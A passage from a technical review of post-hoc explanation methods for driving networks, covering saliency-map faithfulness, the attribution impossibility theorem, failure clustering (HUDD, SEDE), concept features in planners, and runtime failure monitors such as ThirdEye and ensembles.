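They also object that deletion tests cover only one kind of question. An engineer may want to know why a detector reported a cyclist rather than a pedestrian, and a map can do well on deletion by highlighting the person's body, which supports both classes. Their alternative is to remove the regions that supposedly favoured the wrong class $B$ over the right class $A$, and measure the gap

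$$f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)$$

where $x_\alpha$ is the image without the top fraction $\alpha$ of pixels and $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the two probabilities. If a handlebar-shaped railing caused the mistake, removing it should make "pedestrian" more likely relative to "cyclist". Elisha and colleagues tested this on ordinary photographs, so how well existing maps would do on confusions between road users is still open.

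### Pruned traffic-sign networks

Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller is Better*, used ROAD to test saliency maps for traffic-sign classifiers on the German sign benchmark and on LISA, an American dataset with 47 types of sign. They computed the maps with the input gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. For an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on LISA, accuracy barely changed as they removed the pixels that the maps ranked highest. They concluded that these maps do not reflect how the network makes its decisions.

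As a remedy, Suwal and colleagues propose pruning, which here means deleting the least important 10% to 20% of the weights. On LISA, removing the highlighted pixels mostly reduced accuracy faster in pruned networks than in ordinary ones, which they take to mean that pruning makes the maps more faithful. In most cases, the networks lost little accuracy. After pruning and further training, for example, VGG-16 fell from 97.6% to about 95%, and two of the three pruned versions of ResNet-18 improved slightly.

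A steeper fall could also mean that pruned networks cope less well with missing pixels, whichever ones are removed. Comparing the results with those for randomly chosen pixels would have helped separate the two explanations, but Suwal and colleagues report no such comparison. The flat curve could also mean two things: the maps may have picked the wrong pixels, or the network may recognise a sign from whatever is left. Signs are simple shapes in a few uniform colours, so filling a gap from the neighbouring pixels may restore much of what was there.

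The advantage also did not extend to the German signs, where the results for ordinary and pruned networks overlapped. Suwal and colleagues' measure of sparsity hardly changed, although they describe the pruned networks' maps as sparser. On a scale from 0 to 1, most scores were within 0.02 of those for the ordinary network, and where the differences were largest, the pruned networks' maps were less sparse. The maps became more plausible to a human viewer, but that is not evidence that they are faithful to the network.

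The study shows that a saliency map can't be assumed to be faithful even for recognizing cropped signs, the simplest perception task in a car, but it doesn't establish that pruning helps.

### Changing the map without changing the output

Ghorbani and colleagues showed that an invisible alteration of the image, like the one in an adversarial example, can leave the predicted class the same and change the saliency map instead. For an image $x$ and its map $E(x)$, the attack looks for a small change $\delta$ that solves

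$$\max_{\delta} \; D\bigl(E(x), E(x + \delta)\bigr) \quad \text{with } |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every pixel } i$$

while the predicted class stays the same. $D$ measures how different the two maps are, and $\epsilon$ is small enough that nobody sees the change.

This is possible because a function's slope can vary wildly while its value barely moves. Take

$$f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x)$$

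which never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01. Its slope is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which swings between 11 and −9. Changing $x$ from 0 to 0.003 changes the output by only about 0.004, but a gradient map would go from strongly positive to strongly negative.

Adebayo and colleagues cite Kindermans and colleagues for another kind of manipulation, which adds a constant to every input and adjusts the network to cancel it. Suppose a network multiplies a pixel's value of 0.1 by a weight of 2. A method that multiplies the input by the gradient gives the pixel a score of 0.2. Adding 0.5 to the pixel and subtracting 1 inside the network leaves the output unchanged but raises the score to 1.2. Integrated Gradients has the same problem unless the user shifts the baseline as well.

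Defenders can fairly answer that nobody attacks the images in an engineer's own test set, and that the gradient map in the first example is right because the function really is that jagged. But that jaggedness limits the map's usefulness. Two consecutive video frames differ by much more than an invisible alteration, so a map that is correct for one frame may be no help in understanding the next. SmoothGrad helps because averaging over noisy copies would give a slope of about 1 in the example, which is what most users want to know.

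The attacks matter more when the person who supplies the explanation has an interest in the result. After a crash, an investigator should compute the saliency maps from the original recording and check that adding a little noise doesn't change them much.

### The impossibility theorem

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have the best mathematical justification of all saliency methods. Even so, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without further assumptions, their scores can be no better than random guessing at predicting what a network would do if a feature changed.

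The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Completeness is the property already described for Integrated Gradients, except that the baseline $\mu$ may now be a whole set of images, so the formula uses their average output:

$$\sum_j \Phi(f, \mu, x)_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X)$$

Here $f$ is the network and $\Phi(f, \mu, x)_j$ is the score of feature $j$. A method is linear if, whenever a network adds up a separate function of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get on its own.

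An example with one feature shows the problem. Let $x$ be the brightness of a traffic light's lamp, which is actually 0.8 and has a baseline of 0. Network A gives "red light" a score of $x/2$. Network B gives it a score of $x$ up to a brightness of 0.6, and $1.2 - x$ above that. Both networks output 0 at the baseline and 0.4 for the actual lamp, so a complete method has to attribute 0.4 to the lamp's brightness in both cases. But making the lamp slightly brighter raises the output of A and lowers the output of B.

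Suppose a user who sees the score of 0.4 answers "lowers" with probability $p$. The user is right about B with probability $p$ and right about A with probability $1 - p$. These add up to 1 for any $p$, just as they would for someone who answered without looking at the score. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that a sufficiently flexible type of network contains such pairs for any two behaviours the user might want to tell apart. If sensitivity and specificity are the user's worst-case chances of being right about each behaviour, then

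$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its actual value and the baseline includes values outside the range that the question is about, as a black baseline image normally does. The second is that the type of network can continue the same local behaviour in many different ways, using straight pieces as in the example. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this.

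This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that the scores usually mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case, with a proof for polynomial functions and experiments on eight datasets of tables and images, and the methods often failed there too. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and a positive result for methods that score groups of features together. The positive result gives some theoretical support for scoring image patches jointly, as VX-CODE does.

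The theorem does not cover every case. The plain gradient reliably predicts the effect of an extremely small change, and the scores are reliable for linear models. The proof doesn't apply to Grad-CAM and occlusion because they are not complete, though that is no evidence in their favour. The scores also correctly divide up the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, as they were designed to do, but it is a mistake to read them as predictions.

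Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users who want predictions change the feature and run the network again, many times if necessary. In their comparison, this simple approach could do better than many complex methods.

### Which claims about faithfulness hold up

Saliency maps can support narrow claims about the network. An input gradient gives the network's exact response to a tiny change in the image, and an occlusion map records how the output changed when a grey square covered each part of the image. Engineers usually want to conclude more, for example that because the map highlights a traffic light, the car would have driven on if the light had been green. No map supports that conclusion without another run of the network. Maps that barely depend on the trained weights, or that leave out the last layers, do not support even the narrow claims.

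Counterfactuals describe the network better because their central claim, that the network gave Go for this image, is an observation. The randomisation tests do not undermine that claim, and counterfactual methods check their results by querying the network, which is the alternative recommended alongside the theorem. Zablocki is therefore right to call counterfactuals more faithful than saliency maps, as long as the claim concerns the whole altered image. Showing that the green lamp caused the change requires another experiment in which only the lamp differs.

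For model translation, the measured fidelity holds for inputs like those in the test set. There is much less support for the claim that the network follows the surrogate's rule, and COMPAS shows why even very high fidelity doesn't establish it. When two cues nearly always occur together, a rule based on either one will fit. Engineers can separate the cues by collecting images of pedestrians away from crossings and of crossings without pedestrians. If the network and the rule about stripes disagree on those images, the rule was wrong, however closely it matched the network before.

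## Do post-hoc explanations help engineers find faults?

An engineer who already suspects that a pedestrian detector relies on the stripes of zebra crossings can test the idea without an explanation. An explanation would help more before anyone has thought of the stripes. Even a perfectly faithful explanation is no use at that point if the engineer notices nothing unusual in it, while a less faithful one may still suggest something worth testing.

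Several of the successes with saliency maps, such as the dots next to fire hydrants and the wolves on snow, involved faults that researchers had planted. These experiments show that a map can confirm a suspected fault. Whether maps lead engineers to faults that nobody suspected is harder to study, because there is no list of those faults to check against. A group at the University of Luxembourg has tried, working with IEE, a supplier of systems that monitor the inside of a car.

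### HUDD: sorting failures by relevance

A network with 90% accuracy fails on 1,000 of 10,000 test images, and engineers have to look through the failures to find out what they have in common. Adding a heat map to each failure doesn't reduce the work. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, presented a method called HUDD that sorts the failures into groups first:

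1. The software runs layer-wise relevance propagation on every failure and keeps the relevance scores of the neurons in each inner layer.
2. It rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. If $H_a^L$ holds the scores of image $a$ in layer $L$, the distance between two failures is
$$d_L(a, b) = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \bigl(H_a^L[i,j] - H_b^L[i,j]\bigr)^2}$$
3. It merges the closest images into clusters, repeats this for every layer, and keeps the layer whose clusters are tightest.
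4. An engineer looks at a few images from each cluster and names the likely cause.
5. Engineers collect or generate new images. The software picks the ones closest to the failures in each cluster, and the engineers label only those.
6. The software duplicates images from the smaller clusters until all clusters are the same size, adds them to the original training data, and retrains the network.

If a network fails on two images for the same reason, both failures should depend on the same neurons, even if the images' pixels look different. Inner layers suit this comparison because they filter out much of the background. Duplicating images for retraining matters for safety because it gives a cause behind 2% of the failures as much weight as one behind 30%.

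Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on six networks. Four monitor the driver, using simulated images to estimate gaze direction, head position, whether the eyes are closed, and the location of 27 points on the face. The other two use real photographs, one to detect eyeglasses and the other to classify traffic signs. Only the traffic-sign network processes images of the road. HUDD produced between 14 and 20 clusters for most networks, and 71 for the network that locates points on the face. An engineer who looks at five images per cluster would see between 1.5% and 23% of the failures.

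The researchers used the simulator's settings to check whether the clusters matched real causes. They listed in advance the values likely to cause failures, such as a gaze angle on the border between two classes. A cluster passed if one setting varied much less across its images than across all the failures, and if that setting's average in the cluster was close to a listed value. For gaze direction, 13 of 15 clusters passed, as did 8 of 14 for closed eyes and 15 of 17 for head position.

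The test was fairly lenient, at least for gaze. Each class covers 45 degrees, and an average within 11.25 degrees of a border counted as close. Half of all angles are that close, so a cluster of similar gaze angles had an even chance of passing whatever the real cause was. HUDD also got credit only for causes the researchers had already thought of.

The clusters that did not pass are better evidence of discovery. In two head-position clusters, the faces had visible white teeth, which never appeared in the training images. Some of the clusters for closed eyes contained narrow, almond-shaped eyes. An engineer might well have suspected neither. But Fahmy and colleagues did not report testing the same images with the mouths closed to see whether the teeth caused the errors.

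*HUDD* (Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, 2022) sorts the causes of errors into four kinds: borderline cases, gaps in the training data, missing output classes, and limits of the simulator. For example, one cluster of images showed eyes looking straight at the centre, but the gaze network had no class for that. Engineers can see from the cluster that they need to change the network's outputs, because more training images can't fix the problem.

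Retraining gave these results, averaged over ten runs:

| Network | Accuracy before | After HUDD | After labelling the same number of random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% |
| Closed eyes | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% |
| Head position | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% |
| Points on the face | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% |

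The last column shows the better of two simpler procedures. Most of the improvement evidently came simply from having new images. For the points on the face, accuracy rose by 30.24 percentage points with HUDD and by 28.84 without it. HUDD itself added between 0.3 and 2.1 points, and even this may be an overestimate, because HUDD chose new images that resembled the failures in the test set and the researchers then measured accuracy on the same test set.

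### Do the relevance scores help with sorting?

HUDD needs access to the network's weights, but an engineer might be able to sort the failures just as well by what the pictures look like. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) compared 99 combinations of features and clustering algorithms. Some used HUDD's relevance scores. Others used features from standard image networks such as VGG-16, which were trained on ordinary photographs and had no connection with the network under test.

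The comparison covered three driver-monitoring networks, a network that checks the rear seats for unattended children, and two networks that process images of the road. One of these two predicts the steering angle and has the same design as PilotNet, and the other locates cars. The researchers took images that a network had handled correctly and altered them until it failed, for example by blurring or darkening them or by drawing masks or sunglasses on drivers' faces. Because they knew the cause of each failure, they could calculate purity, the share of a cluster's images that have the same cause, and coverage, the share of causes that have at least one cluster with a purity of 90% or more.

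| Features used for sorting | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image features (VGG-16) | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| HUDD's relevance scores, best version | 63.1% | 76.7% |

Attaoui and colleagues think relevance scores did worse because they mainly reflect which parts of an image mattered, while blur, noise and darkness affect the whole image. Two blurred faces, one with a shadow on the mouth and the other with a shadow on the eyes, can produce different scores and so be put in different clusters, even though blur caused both failures.

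The choice of alterations put HUDD at a disadvantage. For the steering network and the car detector, all four alterations (noise, blur, darkness and a change of scale) affected the whole image. A test with partly hidden cars or misleading road markings might have given different results.

The researchers also sorted failures they had not created, using three of the driver-monitoring networks. The best version of HUDD produced the purest clusters, at 92% compared with 87% for the VGG-16 features, but it covered 91% of the known causes, while the VGG-16 features covered all of them. Relevance scores apparently contain useful information about a network's own failures, but this experiment gives little reason to prefer them to a method that doesn't use the network.

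This result is awkward for post-hoc explanation because the VGG-16 clusters can show an engineer that the steering network fails in the dark, yet they contain no information about how that network computes its output. Knowing that it fails in the dark may still be enough to decide which images to collect next.

Coverage with the VGG-16 features fell from 100% to 85% when a cause accounted for less than 18% of the images, and no version did well on causes below 5%. The method also produced 174 clusters for 28 causes, so an engineer would see each cause about six times.

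### SEDE: describing failures with rules

An engineer looking at a cluster of faces turned to the left may miss that the light also comes from an unusual angle. In *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) therefore had software describe the clusters. Their method, SEDE, starts from HUDD's clusters of real photographs and tries to recreate each cluster in a simulator.

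It uses genetic algorithms, which combine and slightly change the most promising simulator settings over many rounds. The first search looks for varied images that belong to the cluster. The second looks for images in the cluster on which the network fails, and the third looks for very similar images that the network gets right. A rule-learning program then finds the settings that separate the failures from the correct outputs. One such rule might be that the network fails when the driver's head is turned by more than 60 degrees and the illumination angle is above 45 degrees.

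This is a limited form of model translation, because the rule predicts only whether the network will fail, not what it will output. An engineer can test the rule by generating new images that fit it. According to Fahmy and colleagues, accuracy dropped by up to 80% in the conditions that the rules described, and retraining on images generated from the rules raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. Engineers can also use the rules to estimate how often drivers will meet a condition, which they can't do with a folder of similar pictures.

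The researchers applied SEDE to two networks that estimate head position and one that locates points on the face. It recreated 27 of the 31 clusters, including all 11 for the network with the more detailed simulator. The three searches took 80 hours on average with the simpler simulator and 400 hours with the more detailed one.

SEDE can only describe causes that correspond to a simulator setting, so its rules could not mention teeth, which neither simulator had a setting for. Some conditions in a rule may also be accidental. The rule learner leaves out any setting whose values overlap between failures and correct outputs, so SEDE adds the range of that setting that the failures happened to cover. The real photographs for head position showed only two people, one for training and one for testing, so some rules may describe problems with one person's face.

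### Faults that cause no failures in testing

HUDD and SEDE both start from images that the network is known to get wrong. A spurious correlation that also holds in the test set, like the one between pedestrians and zebra stripes, may not cause any errors there. To find it, the engineer would have to notice something odd in the explanation of a correct output.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added artificial cues, such as a blurred background, to training images and confirmed that the resulting classifiers relied on them. They then tested whether saliency maps, scores for named concepts, or rankings of influential training images would reveal the cue to someone who did not know about it.

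A user who doesn't know about the cue may well be looking at images that don't contain it, so the researchers compared the explanations of faulty and normal classifiers on ordinary images. If the explanations look alike, the user has no reason to suspect a fault. The researchers concluded that the explanations were ineffective at revealing unknown cues, especially cues that are hard to see, such as blur. Saliency maps also sometimes indicated that a classifier relied on a cue when it didn't.

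The experiments did not involve driving, but the problem carries over. If a pedestrian detector relies on crossing stripes, its saliency map for a pedestrian on a plain road cannot show this, because the image has no stripes to highlight. An engineer would need to see a map for a pedestrian on a crossing, and even then might take the highlighted stripes for a sensible use of context.

A counterfactual could in principle do better, because the search for one may add stripes to a street that had none. But Adebayo and colleagues did not test counterfactuals or model translation.

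### Do people notice the errors?

A user also has to draw the right conclusion from an explanation, and the larger studies with saliency maps are discouraging. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people and 11 experts to judge whether an image classifier's answer was right. Saliency maps were no more effective than showing people similar training images. When telling dog breeds apart, people who saw maps and could overrule the classifier did worse than the classifier alone.

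*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested several kinds of visual explanation, including Grad-CAM, on nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations made people trust predictions even when the predictions were wrong, and people could not reliably use them to tell right predictions from wrong ones. In the husky experiment, the cue was the same in every picture and easy to name, which may explain why its results seem to conflict with these. Both larger studies used photographs of animals or everyday objects, so they are only indirect evidence about engineers who know their network and have time to compare many maps.

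The evidence on driving tasks, such as Zemni and colleagues' user study of counterfactuals, is more encouraging, but there is much less of it. Attaoui and colleagues also cite their earlier user study, in which five random images per cluster were enough for people to identify the cause of a failure. That study supports showing people groups of similar failures, with or without a heat map.

### Concepts inside end-to-end driving networks

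Motzkus, who works at the car supplier AUMOVIO, and Bernhard think saliency maps are too coarse for end-to-end driving. The maps show where in the image a network focuses, but not what the network has learned to represent. They also tend to highlight only the most prominent influence on a driving decision, which usually depends on several. In *Driving the Wrong Way* (July 2026), Motzkus and Bernhard therefore analysed the features inside two driving networks, GTRS and iPad.

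Both networks score a set of possible paths and choose the best. For each path, GTRS computes a list of 256 numbers that summarises the scene, but each number may mix several meanings. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites this list as a combination of separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Formally,

$$x \approx Dz$$

where $x$ is the original list, the columns of $D$ are the learned features, and $z$ says how strongly each feature is present. In the version they chose, at most 64 of 256 features could be active for one path. They then looked at the scenes that activated a feature most strongly and gave it a meaning, such as "car ahead". (They also computed a relevance map for each feature, but warn that these maps can mislead when a feature stands for lighting or the layout of a scene.)

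GTRS has separate outputs for avoiding collisions, obeying traffic lights, making progress and so on. To measure how feature $i$ affects output $h$, the software replaces the feature's value with its average $\bar{z}_i$ and records the change:

$$I_{h,i} = \mathbb{E}_z \Bigl[\,\bigl|f_h(z) - f_h\bigl(z^{(i \leftarrow \bar{z}_i)}\bigr)\bigr|\,\Bigr]$$

This showed that a "car ahead" feature influences the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that the network has learned a correlation, because a car close in front often means a junction or a traffic light. If so, the network might misjudge a red light on an empty road. An ordinary saliency map would probably not have raised this suspicion, since a highlighted car in front of the vehicle looks reasonable. The measurement shows that the feature affects the score, but "car ahead" is the researchers' interpretation of what the feature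 represents. Erasing the car from the camera images would have been a more direct test.

They also found that iPad does not use its rear camera image. Removing the image changed none of the features, and the network's output had no measurable gradient with respect to that camera. An engineer could have found this by blanking out the image and comparing the planned paths.

The researchers then tried to improve GTRS by switching off three features, without retraining the network. They evaluated the result on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths on recorded drives:

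| Score on NAVSIM (higher is better) | With autoencoder | Three features switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding collisions the car would cause | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The altered network did better overall than the original network without the autoencoder, which scored 0.524. It planned more cautious paths and made less progress.

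The improvement is weaker evidence for the value of explanations than it looks. Motzkus and Bernhard picked the first of the three features because it had a negative influence on several outputs, and the other two because they were correlated with it. They do not say what any of the three represents, so making the change did not require understanding a fault. They also report no comparison with switching off three other features. The autoencoder alone can shift the score noticeably, as a larger version scored 0.552 with no features switched off.

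The repair did not settle the problem with traffic lights either. GTRS already had a nearly perfect traffic-light score, so the score could hardly improve. The benchmark may contain too few scenes in which the correlation would mislead the network.

### Better test scores, but no proof of better driving

The kinds of explanation have exposed rather different faults, and researchers have repaired only some of them:

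| Explanation | Faults exposed | Effect of a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Reliance on planted dots and on licence plates | No repair reported |
| Clusters of relevance scores (HUDD) | Borderline cases, missing classes, gaps in the training images | Higher test accuracy, mostly because of the additional images |
| Rules about failures (SEDE) | Combinations of conditions, such as head position and lighting | Accuracy up to 18 points higher |
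| Counterfactuals | Reliance on how close parked cars stand, which may or may not be a fault | No repair reported |
| Model translation | A losing position in simplified Pong | The tree no longer loses, but the network is unchanged |
| Features inside a driving network | Influence of the car ahead on the traffic-light score, an unused rear camera | Higher benchmark score from a different change |

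An engineer can choose a method partly by the kind of fault. Saliency maps suit compact cues in one place, and counterfactuals suit properties such as colour or distance. Rules are better when a failure needs two conditions at once, if a simulator can vary both. For darkness or blur, sorting the failures by ordinary image features works better than any saliency map tested so far.

None of these studies followed an unsuspected fault in a road-facing network from the explanation to a confirming experiment, a repair and a test drive. HUDD came closest to a complete procedure, but it worked mainly with pictures of drivers' faces, and its repairs did barely better than labelling random images. The case for using explanations to find faults therefore depends mostly on how little time they take. An hour with saliency maps is worthwhile if it produces one suspicion worth testing, but an engineer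 who finds none has learned very little about whether the network is sound.

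## Can post-hoc explanations warn of a failure while the car is driving?

Software could check every saliency map while the car is driving, which people in the car have no time to do, and raise an alarm when one looks wrong. The hypothesis is that a network's output is less trustworthy when it depends on unusual evidence or on a very small part of the scene. If a steering network normally responds to lane markings and suddenly responds to a row of trees, its next command may be bad, and a driver or a backup system could take over.

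An alarm based on saliency maps can work even if the maps aren't faithful to the network's computation, as long as failures follow unusual maps more often than normal ones. Engineers can test this by counting how many failures the alarm catches and how often it sounds when no failure follows.

### Predicting steering errors from maps

Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a second network to predict PilotNet's steering errors. They first trained PilotNet on 54,000 images from a front camera and computed its saliency maps with VisualBackProp. The second network had the same architecture but received only the maps, and it learned to predict the difference between PilotNet's steering angle and the correct one. An accurate network makes too few mistakes to learn from, so they took the maps for training the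 second network from a weakly trained version of PilotNet.

They counted any steering error above five degrees as unsafe. For comparison, they also trained a failure predictor on the camera images themselves:

| Steering wheel angle | Unsafe errors caught from maps | Unsafe errors caught from images |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30° to 60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60° to 90° | 68% | 68% |

The maps helped most on straight roads and gentle curves. A map leaves out much of the scene, which may make learning from a small dataset easier. But Mohseni and colleagues did not report how many false alarms either predictor raised. A predictor that raised an alarm on every frame would catch every error, so the one trained on maps may have caught more errors only because it raised more alarms.

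PilotNet also did worst at junctions and in sharp turns, perhaps because it had no navigation data. A camera image doesn't show whether the driver intends to turn at the next junction. In those cases, the second network may have learned to recognise junctions rather than signs of faulty perception.

### ThirdEye

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, measured false alarms as well, and let the network steer a simulated car. The network was DAVE-2, the NVIDIA design later known as PilotNet. For every camera image, their software computes a SmoothGrad map from 20 noisy copies and turns it into a suspicion score in one of three ways:

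- It takes the average brightness of the map.
- It takes the average change since the previous frame's map.
- It measures how badly an autoencoder reproduces the map. This is a network that compresses its input, here to two numbers, and then tries to restore it. It has seen only maps from normal driving, so it should do poorly on unfamiliar ones.

The software then keeps the highest score in each short window of driving and sounds the alarm if that score exceeds a threshold that 95% of scores from normal driving stay below. It therefore needs no examples of failures, and the expected false alarm rate in normal conditions is 5%.

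The second score was among the two best, but its formula may not measure what it appears to. For a map $h_t$ with $N$ values, the paper gives

$$\nabla h_t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(h_{t,i} - h_{t-1,i}\bigr)$$

Increases and decreases cancel out in this sum. If a bright spot jumped from the lane to the trees without changing brightness, the score would be zero, so the formula as printed tracks the map's overall brightness, not where the bright spots are.

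The tests covered 71 laps in a driving simulator, in which the car left the track 349 times. In 51 laps, a network without defects drove in rain, snow, fog or darkness. In the other 20, defective networks, such as ones trained on wrongly labelled data, drove in sunshine. With the second score, ThirdEye warned of 99% of the failures on average, and of 98% when the warning had to come three seconds ahead. About 44% of its alarms were correct. SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that checks only how unfamiliar the camera image looks, warned of 86% of the failures, and 31% of its alarms were correct.

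These results overstate how well ThirdEye works, because defective networks caused two thirds of the failures, while Stocco and colleagues counted false alarms on laps driven by a network without defects. A monitor that only recognised defective networks, and sounded an alarm the whole time one was driving, would get a perfect score on that part of the test. The laps in bad weather are closer to what a carmaker needs to test. ThirdEye caught at least 96% of those failures on average, but only about a third of its alarms were real.

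### Ensembles did better

Two of ThirdEye's developers later helped compare it with monitors that use no explanations. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) tested deep ensembles, in which engineers train several copies of the driving network from different random starting weights and treat disagreement between them as a warning. For example, the output is probably safe if five copies steer by 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2 degrees, but probably not if they steer by −10, 4, 15, 0 and 6 degrees. They also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a single network many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off.

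Both this study and the original test of ThirdEye ranked monitors by

$$F_3 = \frac{10 \cdot P \cdot R}{9P + R}$$

where precision $P$ is the share of alarms that were real and recall $R$ the share of failures caught. The formula gives recall much more weight. A monitor that catches every failure still scores 71% if only one alarm in five is real.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | $F_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
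| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78% | 94% | 90% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 37% | 92% | 76% |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75% |
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 66% |

ThirdEye beat SelfOracle by 85% to 57% in 2022, but lost by 66% to 75% when Grewal and colleagues compared them again. They used the simulator and recordings from the earlier work, but counted 265 failures instead of 349, matched the time windows to the real frame rate, and chose the best threshold for each monitor. If such changes can reverse the ranking, neither result is a good guide to how the two monitors would compare on a road.

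The ensembles' lead is much larger, but Grewal and colleagues had to train new networks for the ensembles and apparently ran them on images recorded while other networks were driving. Disagreement on those images may show that the car was already in an unusual position, but it doesn't measure the uncertainty of the network that was steering.

### Matching traffic signs to prototypes

Unusual maps are easier to define for traffic signs, because signs of one class look alike and fill the cropped picture. *Insufficiency-Driven DNN Error Detection in the Context of SOTIF* (Hacker and Seewig, 2023) studies error detection in sign recognition. According to *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the method matches a sign's attribution map to prototypes and warns when the recognition seems unreliable. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) applies a similar idea to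 concepts inside a network. It compares how much each concept contributed to a prediction with typical cases, and uses the difference to flag spurious behaviour and unfamiliar inputs.

Suppose that, for correctly recognised 30 km/h signs, most of the attribution usually falls on the first digit. If half of the attribution for a new sign falls on a sticker near its edge, the map matches the prototype poorly and the software can reject the output. But if dirt makes the 3 look like an 8, most of the attribution may still fall on the first digit, and the map may well match the prototype for an 80 km/h sign. Comparing where the attribution falls would miss this error. False pedestrian detections in LiDAR data can have normal-looking maps for the same reason.

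### Maps for planners with six cameras

In May 2026, Yang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, three end-to-end planners that take images from six cameras and output a path. They used each planner's published weights.

Their software divides all six images into small regions and looks for the ones that determine the path. Let $V$ be the set of all regions, $\hat{y}$ the path the planner outputs for the full images, and $\hat{y}(S)$ its path when only the regions in $S$ are visible. The score of $S$ is

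$$F(S) = -\lambda_{\text{suf}}\,\|\hat{y}(S) - \hat{y}\|_2 + \lambda_{\text{nec}}\,\|\hat{y}(V \setminus S) - \hat{y}\|_2$$

The first term measures sufficiency, which is high if the visible regions alone reproduce the path. The second measures necessity, which is high if hiding those regions changes the path. Suppose both weights are 1. Showing the planner only the car ahead and one lane line shifts its path by 0.5 metres from the original, and hiding only those two shifts it by 4 metres. The score is −0.5 + 4 = 3.5. For a patch of sky, the shifts might be 5 and 0.1 metres, which gives −4.9.

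Yang and colleagues use both terms because either one can mislead on its own. A region can be sufficient but redundant, and hiding a region can change the path just because the altered image looks strange.

Finding the best order of regions takes many runs of the planner, so the search has two stages. The software first combines neighbouring regions into groups and ranks the groups, each time adding the one that raises the score most. It then ranks the regions inside each group, with all higher-ranked groups already visible. Each region's saliency is the amount it added to the score. With 300 regions, a one-stage search would score 45,150 sets, while a two-stage search with 30 groups of ten would score 465 sets for the groups and 1,650 for the regions inside them. In tests, the two-stage search was about four to five times as fast.

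The software then reduces the six maps to three numbers. The first is entropy, which measures how widely the attribution spreads over all pixels:

$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is pixel $i$'s share of the total. If 100 pixels share the attribution equally, $H$ is 4.6, and if a million do, it is 13.8.

The second is spatial variance, the average squared distance of the attribution from its centre within each image:

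$$\sigma^2 = \sum_{c} w_c \sum_{i \in c} q_i\, \|r_i - \bar{r}_c\|^2$$

Here $w_c$ is camera $c$'s share of the total attribution, $q_i$ is pixel $i$'s share of the attribution in that camera, $r_i$ is the pixel's position, and $\bar{r}_c$ is the centre.

The third is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of incomes. It measures how unequally the attribution is distributed over the $C = 6$ cameras:

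$$\text{Gini} = \frac{\sum_c \sum_{c'} |m_c - m_{c'}|}{2C \sum_c m_c}$$

where $m_c$ is the total attribution in camera $c$. It is 0 if all cameras have equal amounts, 0.33 if the front camera has half and the others a tenth each, and 0.83 if one camera has everything.

Low entropy, low variance and a high Gini coefficient all mean that the path depends on little evidence. Yang and colleagues reason that dirt on one lens or a passing lorry could then change the path. This is plausible, but a good planner should also depend heavily on a few hundred pixels when a child runs into the road. ThirdEye's developers expected the opposite, that attention would scatter into the background before a failure. The published correlations don't show whether concentrated or scattered evidence signals risk, because Yang and colleagues aligned all of them so that higher values mean higher risk. In a passage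 on possible uses, however, they list "spatially diffuse" evidence among the warning signs.

### Results on recorded drives

Yang and colleagues tested on the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes. They defined one kind of risk as the average distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took, and the other as whether the planned path would run into the recorded position of any obstacle. They fitted simple statistical models that predict each kind of risk from the three numbers.

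They report the collision results as AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of failures caught against the false alarm rate as the alarm threshold varies. This area is the probability that a random moment with a predicted collision gets a higher alarm score than a random moment without one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect alarm gives 1.

| Predictor | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
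| Correlation with path error, three map statistics | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| AUROC for collisions, three map statistics | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
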